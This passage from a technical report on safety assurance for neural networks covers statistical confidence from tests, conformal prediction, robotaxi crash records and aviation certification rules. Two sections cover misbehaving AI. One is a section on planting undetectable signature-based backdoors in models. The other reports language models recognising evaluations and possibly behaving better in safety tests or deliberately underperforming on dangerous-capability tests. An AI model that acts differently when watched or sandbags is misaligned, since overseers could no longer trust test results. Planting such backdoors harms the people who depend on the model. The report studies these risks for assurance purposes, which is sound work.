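Suppose an assessor is 75% confident that a component fails at most once in 100,000 demands and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. The last column of the table shows the effect of a 1% doubt, where the assessor can't rule out a 1% chance that the tests are positively correlated.

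| Failure-free tests | Confidence if the tests are independent | Confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88.1% | 87.3% |
| 50,000 | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 96.5% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 78.9% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 0.3% |

The figures fall in the last column because a million tests without a failure suggest that something is wrong with the tests. A component that fails once in 100,000 demands would almost certainly have failed at least once in that many. Salako and Zhao prove that any doubt of this kind, however small, eventually drives the conservative confidence towards zero.

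The result is different if the component may be fault-free, because a perfect component would also produce the unbroken run. Confidence then rises, but only up to a limit. An assessor who starts 70% confident that there are no faults, with the same 1% doubt, can never get above 98.6%.

A few failures can help, because they show that the tests can reveal faults. Confidence can then approach certainty, although Salako and Zhao find that each failure greatly increases the number of tests required. Assessors don't have to assume complete correlation, which is an extreme assumption. They can, for example, feed known wrong answers to the checking program and see whether it catches them.

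### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a statistical bound on the error of any network. To bound the error of a network that estimates distances from camera images, an engineer could run it on 999 images with known distances and rank the errors from smallest to largest. If the 950th error is 1.8 m, the system reports each later estimate as accurate to within 1.8 m.

The error on a new image is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it lies within the limit with a probability of at least 95%. In general, for an error probability $\alpha$ and $n$ images, the engineer takes the error at position

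$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil.$$

The brackets mean rounding up. The method assumes only that the new image and the old ones are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Images drawn independently from one operational profile meet this condition.

The 95% is an average over all images, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) stress in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. If one image in twenty shows a night scene, the limit could be wrong for every night scene and the guarantee would still hold. A system that processes ten images a second would exceed its limit about once every two seconds. Reducing the error probability to one in a billion would require about a billion images. With fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$ and the only valid limit is infinity.

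### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a form of local robustness for networks that are too large for a verifier. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network gives the leading answer with probability at least $q$, where $q$ is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) prove in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that the leading answer is then the same for every image within a Euclidean distance of

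$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

The system can only estimate $q$ from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, $q$ is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and $R$ is about $3.8\,\sigma$. With $\sigma$ at a quarter of full brightness, $R$ is 0.95. An ordinary ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, so a change of this size spread evenly over all of them could alter each by only about 0.6 of 255 levels.

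The 0.1% chance of error comes from the random noise, not the choice of image, so the guarantee applies to each image separately, including unusual ones. Conformal prediction's guarantee holds only on average across images. However, the guarantee here covers the combined answer of all the noisy copies, not the original network's answer. Running 100,000 passes one after another would take 83 seconds with the image classifier that Sinha and colleagues timed, which needed 0.83 ms per pass.

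### Rare-event simulation

Ordinary simulation needs about 100 billion runs to estimate a probability of one in a billion to within about 10%. Importance sampling needs far fewer because it draws dangerous conditions more often than they really occur. It corrects for this by weighting each failure by its true probability density divided by the density used in the simulation.

Suppose a controller fails when a gust is more than 6 standard deviations stronger than average. If gust strength follows a normal distribution, the probability of this is about one in a billion, and estimating it with a standard error of 10% would take about 100 billion runs of ordinary sampling. An engineer can instead draw the gust strength $z$, measured in standard deviations above average, from a normal distribution with the same spread centred on 6. Weighting each failure by $e^{18-6z}$ corrects for the change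 of distribution, and about 700 runs then give the same accuracy.

This estimate can also be badly wrong. If gusts from the opposite direction, below −6, also cause failures, the altered simulation will almost never produce such a gust. The estimate will then be half the true value, and the error will not be visible in the results. If real gusts vary 10% more than the model assumes, the true probability is about 25 times the estimate.

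The savings are also smaller in realistic problems, where nobody knows in advance which conditions are dangerous. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly et al., 2018) simulated a self-driving car on a motorway and needed 2 to 20 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling. The margin of error on such an estimate covers only the randomness of the runs, not errors in the simulator.

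### Rare behaviour in language models

A developer may test a language model on a few thousand prompts before millions of people start using it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the risk of harmful answers at that larger scale. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if that probability is tiny, rather than only recording whether one appears. They then use extreme value theory, as engineers do for running times, to extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to a much larger set of prompts.

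The forecasts of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry worked for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as in the test. Forecasting improves on counting failures, but it assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that the tail keeps its shape. Going from a thousand prompts to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) reports that, on small models, importance sampling gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's output scores, and both were better than ordinary sampling.

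Language models can also give different answers to the same question, so a single success is weak evidence. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and variants. For comparison, if four independent answers each have a 97% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is 89%.

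Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in a trial panel had got it wrong at least once, so these percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. The test does show that the best models still make elementary mistakes, and that asking each question only once misses many of them. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) similarly argues that a safety test can't predict a model's behaviour, even within the test's own narrow setting, if the model's choices change between repeated runs or when an irrelevant detail changes.

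### When use differs from the tests

A small change in the operational profile can invalidate a bound obtained from a large number of tests. A million failure-free tests show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 inputs in a million cause a failure. If 1% of the inputs in use are of a kind that was never tested, up to 1% of all inputs could cause failures, over 3,000 times as many. If the inputs are all of tested kinds but some have become more common, the increase is limited. For example, if no input is more than five times as likely as it was in the tests, the failure probability is at most five times as high.

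An attacker deliberately changes the mix of inputs a component receives. If one input in a million causes a failure, random tests will seldom find it, but an attacker who knows it can use it every time. The same is true of inputs found by searching for ones that slow a model down.

Retraining changes the component, even if the inputs stay the same. A thousand copies that run for a week without a failure provide 168,000 hours of evidence, enough to claim less than one failure in 56,000 hours. If the developer retrains the network the following week, the new weights have not been tested. Some of the old evidence may still count if the developer can argue that the new version is no worse, and Salako and Zhao cite Bayesian methods for such arguments. That argument is hard to justify for a neural network, because retraining can improve average performance while breaking cases that used to work.

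### Backdoors that tests can't find

A supplier could also hide a fault deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical amount of testing would reveal it. The construction uses a digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check.

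For example, a small colour photograph may have 3,072 colour values, and changing the lowest bit of any of them alters that value by only one level. The supplier could add a hidden check to the network that reads some of these bits and tests whether they form a valid signature of the rest of the image. If they do, the network gives whatever answer the supplier wants. Otherwise, it behaves normally. The supplier can sign any image by making changes too small to see, but nobody without the key can find an image that triggers the backdoor.

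The theorem assumes that the tester can only run the network on chosen inputs and has limited computing time, and that nobody can forge the signatures. Someone who reads the weights might notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a stronger result for one type of model, in which the early layer consists of random weights and training adjusts only the last layer. Even a tester with the full network and its training data can't detect the backdoor in such a model. The supplier plants it by tampering with how the random weights are drawn. The proof assumes that a problem from lattice cryptography is hard to solve, and it does not extend to deep networks in general.

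The failure-free test calculation is still correct for such a network, since a random image has a negligible chance of carrying a valid signature. The danger comes from someone who can choose the image. Even without finding the backdoor, the buyer can add random noise to every image before it reaches the network, which would destroy a signature hidden in the lowest bits.

### Models that recognise tests

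Advanced language models can pick up on signs that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

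On the most pessimistic reading, only the other 4% of runs are evidence of how the model behaves in real use. In that case, 1,000 runs without a failure would count as only 40, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.3% to about 7%. This reading is probably too harsh, because a model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it otherwise would.

In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how these choices differ from what the model would otherwise have done. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of test awareness.

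Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports Anthropic's warning that a model might behave better than usual in a safety test, or deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities. In Salako and Zhao's terms, the successes would then share a cause, so a longer run of them would add little confidence.

If tests followed the operational profile, a model could not tell them from real use. ACAS Xu can be tested this way because its network receives only five numbers, and the same five numbers produce the same advice in a simulator and in the air. An agent that reads files, visits websites and sends messages sees far more of its surroundings, and any part of them may look artificial. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but says that its methods for measuring test recognition are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more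 often than researchers believe.

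## What records from deployed systems show

Operating records come from real use, so they don't depend on how well a test imitates it. But serious failures are rare, so a useful record takes a long time to build up. Driverless taxis now have a large public record because US operators must report their crashes to the federal government.

### How many miles are enough

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the formula for failure-free tests, self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

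Showing that the cars are somewhat better takes much longer, because two similar rates are hard to tell apart. The second row of the table assumes the cars really are 20% better and gives the distance needed for an 80% chance of showing that they are better at all.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
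| Better than human drivers, if the true rate is 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The death rate for human drivers also changes over time. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a self-driving car that is only slightly safer than today's drivers may not be safer than drivers ten years from now.

### What the mileage now supports

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost exactly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it doesn't settle the question of deaths, because their figure assumes that nobody dies and a single death raises it to about 435 million miles. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage still too low to give a statistically significant result.

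A rough check supports this. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) collected police data from Waymo's first four service areas. Human-driven vehicles there had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles off freeways, with each crash counted once for every vehicle in it. At that rate, they would have about six in 271.3 million miles. Waymo could therefore show a lower rate with 95% confidence only if it had at most one over that distance.

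The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance on the same kinds of street would have had about 1,024 crashes causing injury, while its cars had about 183. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the numbers are 58 and 3. A difference this large can be detected far sooner than a 20% improvement.

Teoh and colleagues, who work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), independently reached a similar result. From 2021 to 2024, the period they studied, companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers often didn't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read every incident report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They counted 64 such crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles through the end of 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human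 rate of 4.06.

The next table sets the two sources side by side. Their categories match only roughly.

| Crash type | Injury crashes expected from human drivers (Waymo) | Injury crashes Waymo had | Police-reportable crashes, Waymo's rate divided by the human rate (Teoh and colleagues, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 404 | 15 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 0.30 (0.19–0.47) |
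| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) |

The independent study supports the first three rows. It has too few crashes to support conclusions about pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, so the claim for those groups depends on Waymo's own, longer comparison. Front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. In the independent data, the Waymo car was usually the one in front.

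The size of the improvement depends heavily on the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most and adds an estimate for unreported crashes. Teoh and colleagues' figure covers a region that includes Oakland and has no such estimate. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below the first benchmark and 47% below the second. It's hard to find a reasonable benchmark that reverses the result, but the exact percentage deserves little weight.

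Empty cars also complicate the injury figures, because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside who could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes from all operators with crashes of human-driven cars and found that empty cars account for about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone. Waymo makes the good point that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by 82%, as did injury crashes.

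Insurance claims give another check because they don't depend on what people tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% less frequent than for human drivers in general, and 90% less frequent than for drivers of the newest cars with modern driver aids.

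None of these rates covers other companies, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage to calculate them. Jang avoids the need for mileage by comparing the types of crashes instead of their number. Across all operators, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path is 0.23 to 0.46 times the share among human drivers' crashes. But this comparison can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do.

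The operators also write the reports. Jang's language model classified 20 of 112 crashes that set off an airbag as too minor to report because the operators' descriptions didn't mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this error by counting every crash with an airbag deployment as reportable, but they had no such safeguard for many other details.

### New software and new streets

Kalra and Paddock's calculation treats the miles as tests of one unchanging car. Lorenzo Strigini, in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, says this requires that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo's record meets neither condition. It pools data from every software release, because dividing the data by release would leave too few crashes in each part.

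If a release lasts a month, that would be long enough to notice if it drove as badly as people do. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove about 15 million miles a month in the four older service areas. Human drivers would have had about 58 injury crashes over that distance, while Waymo's cars would have about 10 at their average rate.

At Waymo's average rate, a serious crash happens about every six months at this mileage. A release that doubled the rate would cause one about every three months, and the company would probably have replaced it before anyone could detect the increase.

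Earlier studies put the reduction in crashes at 64% in 2017 and 55% in 2024, close to the 68% of 2026, though the cars and software had changed greatly in between. These similar results are evidence about how the company develops and releases its software, and still give some reason to expect the next release to be as good.

A car's record in a new city can be too short to show whether it reduces serious crashes. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars in Atlanta had 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 5.4 million miles, a statistically significant result. By June 2026 they had driven 8.6 million miles there without a serious crash, which the company lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 serious crashes over that distance, so cars with the same crash rate would have about a 15% chance of having none.

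The comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven little so far, and its main cities get hardly any snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to future locations. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

### Tempe, 2018: a one-second wait

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's reconstruction, the car was travelling at up to 45 mph (72 km/h) and detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was about 100 m away. At that speed it could have stopped in about 33 m with ordinary firm braking. But the software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly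 predicted her path.

About 1.2 seconds before impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent and that its permitted braking could no longer prevent it. Uber's design did not allow emergency braking merely to soften an impact and relied on the operator to take over. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* also describes action suppression, a feature that held back any planned braking for one second so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

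The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). If it had braked at 6 m/s² as soon as the software detected the danger, and the brakes had responded at once, it would have hit her at about 26 km/h. If it had waited a second before braking, it would have braked for only 0.2 seconds and hit her at about 58 km/h.

A WCET bound on the perception network would not have revealed any of these problems. There is no evidence that the network ran late, and engineers had added the one-second wait on purpose. A proof about the network's outputs would have required a specification of "pedestrian with a bicycle, at night, away from a crosswalk", and nobody knows how to write one in terms of sensor readings.

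The system had no bound on the time from first detection to braking. Such a bound would have had to include the changes of classification, the deliberate wait and the operator's response. In runtime assurance terms, the operator was the backup controller, but received control only after braking could no longer avoid the crash. A distracted person's reaction time also has no upper bound. Adding up the delays before the car went on the road would have exposed the handover problem, although it would not have corrected the classification.

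Uber had also removed other safeguards. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and the Volvo's factory-fitted collision avoidance switched off during automated driving.

The earlier record gave little warning. According to Smart Cities Dive, Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes in autonomous mode since September 2016 and had been the striking vehicle in only two. Today's robotaxis are also seldom the striking vehicle, which is one of the findings in their favour. This is a real advantage, but Uber's cars had it too, and they had human operators to help them.

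### San Francisco, 2025: a queue for human help

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left up to 130,000 customers without electricity and many traffic lights dark. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five of them were crowding the intersection outside his home.

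According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it has chosen the safest action. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the road for an answer. Waymo had introduced the checks at an earlier stage of deployment, according to Future Transport News' *Waymo reflects on operations during San Francisco power outage*. The explanation is Waymo's own, but it fits what people saw.

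Such a queue can grow quickly. In a made-up example, 20 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they handle 40 a minute. On a normal day, 10 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises this to 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next request will wait 15 minutes for an answer.

Each car's software could have met every deadline of its own while this happened. The missing bound was on the remote service that all the cars shared, and it would not have been hard to calculate. If $N$ cars can each have one open request, $k$ workers answer them in order, and no answer takes longer than $s$, then the longest wait is about

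$$W \le \frac{N s}{k}.$$

With 1,000 cars and the same 20 workers, the wait is 25 minutes. A planner who assumes that cars ask for help independently would not expect this wait, just as an engineer who times a program running alone would miss the interference from other programs on the chip.

The fallback, which was to stop and wait, had a similar flaw. One stopped car is usually a nuisance at worst, but many cars stopping at the same junctions can block traffic across a city. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean moving particular cars first. That is difficult when the remote service handles each car separately.

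Waymo eventually had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reports that by early January Waymo was updating the whole fleet to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. This should reduce requests but doesn't by itself cap them, since something other than a power cut could also cause many cars to send requests at once.

### Evidence that comes after release

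Deployment can expose causes of failure that nobody anticipated. The confirmation checks were a sensible precaution for a single car, and their effect on a large fleet became clear only during a real power cut. But a problem appears in the records only if someone measures it. Waymo's safety comparison counts crashes, so it leaves out a car that blocks a junction for an hour without being hit.

The longest wait for an answer that Saturday is not an upper bound. A larger fleet, or an earthquake that cut the phone network as well as the power, could produce a longer one. The crash record doesn't establish a worst case either, because it contains only the situations that the cars have met so far.

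Developers also can't use a system's deployment record to justify its first release, because the record doesn't exist yet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would have to supplement road tests with simulation and other methods, and that some uncertainty would still remain. They suggested pilot schemes in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability, with rules that change as evidence comes in. At its 2026 pace, Waymo drives 275 million miles in about a year and a half, instead of the 12.5 years they calculated, but it drives them on public streets, with passengers in many of the cars.

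## What evidence certification rules ask for

Regulators have to decide whether to approve a component before it has an operating record, so certification rules set out the evidence its developer must produce. The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. Engineers first assign each program a design assurance level (DAL) based on the worst effect a failure could have, and higher levels require more evidence. The last column of the table shows how far the two agencies and industry have got with guidance for learned components.

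| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise | Review of worst-case timing | Joint guidance for learned components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement and branch, and each condition's own effect on its branch | Required | None agreed |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and branch | Required | None agreed |
| C | Major | Every statement | Required | In draft |
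| D | Minor | No coverage target | Not required | In draft |

### Time and memory

At DO-178C levels A to C, the developer must review the code's worst-case execution time, stack use and memory use. The final summary for the regulator must state the remaining margins and how the developer determined them. DO-178C doesn't require static analysis, so a developer may also argue from measurements if the regulator finds the argument convincing.

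Kaestner, Huembert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Determining Worst-Case Execution Time Bounds for Multi-core Processors* that safety standards for cars and aircraft commonly require proof that real-time tasks meet their deadlines. This requires calculating each program's worst-case execution time (WCET) and its worst-case response time, which includes time spent waiting for other programs.

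EASA's AMC 20-193 and the FAA's matching AC 20-193 add rules about interference on multi-core chips. The developer has to find the interference channels, the shared parts of the chip through which one core can delay another, and show how the design keeps the delay within limits. One such channel slowed the copying of input in ACETONE's four-core code. If the platform reliably isolates programs from each other, the developer can bound each program's timing separately. Otherwise, the timing evidence has to cover all of them running together. These rules are hard to satisfy on a graphics processor whose manufacturer doesn't publish how its parts share memory.

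The timing rules in DO-178C do not depend on whether a program was produced by training. They are probably the easiest part of the standard to meet for a small feed-forward network written in plain C.

### Full coverage from a single test

DO-178C also requires traceability. Every piece of code must trace back to a requirement, and every requirement must have tests. The developer then measures how much of the code those tests ran. Code that never ran either needs another test or does something no requirement calls for, so coverage is one of the standard's main safeguards against unintended behaviour.

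Code coverage doesn't work as a measure of how thoroughly a neural network has been tested. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can reach 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. For example, in the toy network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the input $x = 1$ makes the first node positive and cuts the second to zero, so a program that loops over the nodes runs every statement and takes both sides of its only branch. If training had given the second node a weight of −10 instead of −1, the test would still pass, since the output would still be 1. But at $x = -1$ the output would be 10 instead of 1, and nothing in the coverage report would reveal the error.

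Traceability fails for a similar reason. An ACAS Xu network has 13,305 parameters, and none of their values can be traced to a requirement. In the talk *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Cofer (2023), an engineer at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, calls the traceability objectives irrelevant here because neither the weights nor the lines of code represent design choices. Tests based on requirements still have some value, but they can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote or a kind of input missing from the training data.

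### What EASA wants instead

EASA's approach is "learning assurance", a set of objectives for the data, the training and the finished model. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins, summarise the main ones. The developer must test the model on independent data that reflect real operating conditions, show that it tolerates small input changes and abnormal situations, and show that converting it into the onboard program hasn't degraded it. The last objective covers the rounding differences that most network proofs leave out.

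Objective LM-04 asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how badly the model can do on new inputs. EASA leaves the method open and expects a mixture of testing and theory. One textbook bound, Hoeffding's inequality, uses $n$ test examples that played no part in training. With confidence $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true error rate} \le \text{measured error rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

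With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the added term is 1.2 percentage points, so a measured error rate of 1% supports a claim that the true rate is at most 2.2%. Reducing the term to 0.1 points requires 1.5 million examples. Like the guarantee from conformal prediction, this bound applies to the average over the operational profile, not to individual inputs.

EASA is considering formal methods, including proofs about networks, as one way to meet its objectives, but it doesn't require them. At first it will accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and none at level A or B. It also doesn't require less evidence for a network just because the network is a small part of a larger system. This probably makes runtime assurance less attractive to developers, who might have hoped that a proven backup would reduce the evidence needed.

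These objectives are still guidance. EASA has handled early projects under a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), and published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and systems that may operate with no human present.

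### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap starts with low-criticality uses and with models that stay fixed after deployment, and the agency settles new questions with each applicant in a document called an issue paper. In meetings with industry, it has said that it expects developers to specify and then demonstrate the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside its intended conditions, its expected error, the confidence in that estimate, its sensitivity to input changes, and the completeness of its data. Most of these are measurements, and none requires a proof.

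A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has been working since 2019 on a standard that both agencies could accept, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication, with about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot still to work through. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, due on 31 December, with worked use cases to follow in mid-2027.

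| | EASA guidance | FAA expectations | ED-324 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on new inputs | Numerical generalisation bounds | Expected error and level of confidence | Performance thresholds from system requirements |
| Changed inputs | Evidence of robustness, including abnormal conditions | Measured sensitivity | Robustness of the trained model, checked again on the target hardware |
| Formal methods | Possible evidence | Not on the FAA's list | Sets objectives; no particular method stated |
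| Running time | Existing software rules | Existing software rules | Existing software rules |
| Levels at first | C and D | Starting with D | C and D |

The ED-324 draft leaves DO-178C unchanged for the code itself, so a level C network still needs its timing and memory use reviewed. If the safety assessment puts a function above level C, the developer can't use ED-324.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is worried about the draft's emphasis on how developers build a model rather than on how the deployed product performs. The concern has some merit because, although a careful process makes some mistakes less likely, two models from the same process can behave differently on the input that matters. However, measurements of the finished model are only as good as the data behind them, and checking that data is largely a matter of process.

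### Proofs about a bearing-life network

In a joint study published in April 2023, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, EASA and Collins tested how formal methods might fit into these rules. They used a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings from a series of sensor-based readings. Maintenance staff use its output on the ground, so a wrong answer doesn't immediately affect a flight.

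The networks and their specifications also appear in the annual verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues list three convolutional networks, which differ in their number of filters and the size of their input. There are three kinds of property:

- Stability requires that small changes in the readings change the estimate only slightly.
- Monotonicity requires the estimate to move the right way as the signs of wear get worse. Ladner and colleagues give shifts of 5% to 20% from a chosen reading.
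- The third kind requires the estimate to stay within an expected range whenever the readings lie within given ranges.

Monotonicity is a particularly good specification because an engineer can be sure of it without knowing the exact answer. For example, more wear shouldn't lengthen a bearing's remaining life, even though nobody knows exactly how long that life is.

The requirements apply to all readings, and the available tools could not verify them over that whole range. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) therefore replaced each global property with local properties around the test points. They first tried to prove each local property with approximate bounds and used simulation to search for counterexamples. They report that the approach works in practice, but the evidence between the test points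 is still statistical, and they left open how well the local properties represent the global one.

*IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA's summary of the study, concludes that formal methods can assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of key objectives. It describes these methods as part of the verification work, and the team still needed statistical methods to assess data quality. It also says that the tools need to scale further. Collins, which supplied the use case and wanted EASA to accept such proofs, had an interest in the result.

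Cofer would allow networks that have a few numerical inputs with known limits even at level A, because a proof could do the job that code coverage does for ordinary software. In one example, a verifier confirmed that a Boeing collision-avoidance network always turns the aircraft away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 m away. But it also found that the aircraft doesn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which a coverage report would not have shown.

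Dense testing can sometimes replace a proof. If the system rounds each of five inputs to one of 20 values, the network can receive only 3.2 million combinations. At 0.6 ms each, a computer can test them all in 32 minutes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* also starts from a complete grid of inputs, and requires its collision-avoidance system to match the original policy at every grid point. This method doesn't work for camera images, because there are too many possible images to test.

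Regulators haven't accepted Cofer's proposal for level A. This leaves the current limits slightly odd, because they depend on how critical a function is and not on how much anyone can prove about the network. The small networks that verifiers handle best can't yet be used in the functions where a proof would be most valuable. EASA's caution is understandable while so few people have experience approving such proofs, but the limit seems too crude to last.

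### Cars, other machines and the EU AI Act

ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, resembles DO-178C in many ways. It has four integrity levels, of which D is the strictest, whereas in DO-178C the strictest is A. It requires an upper estimate of the software's execution time and memory. It also uses code coverage, so the same problem with weights arises.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage the data sets and argue from the evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. It sets no universal error rate, so developers can use proofs, tests and monitoring where each works best, but whether the argument is accepted depends largely on who judges it.

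ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers functional safety in general and sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for class I. They aren't enough for class II, but developers can identify other methods that give the necessary assurance. No known methods give that assurance for class III. TR 5469 can't impose requirements because it is a technical report, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to.

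Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an "appropriate" level throughout their lives. Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions, and may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve robustness. The article gives no numbers and doesn't mention running time, so a system could meet the accuracy and robustness requirements without a WCET bound.

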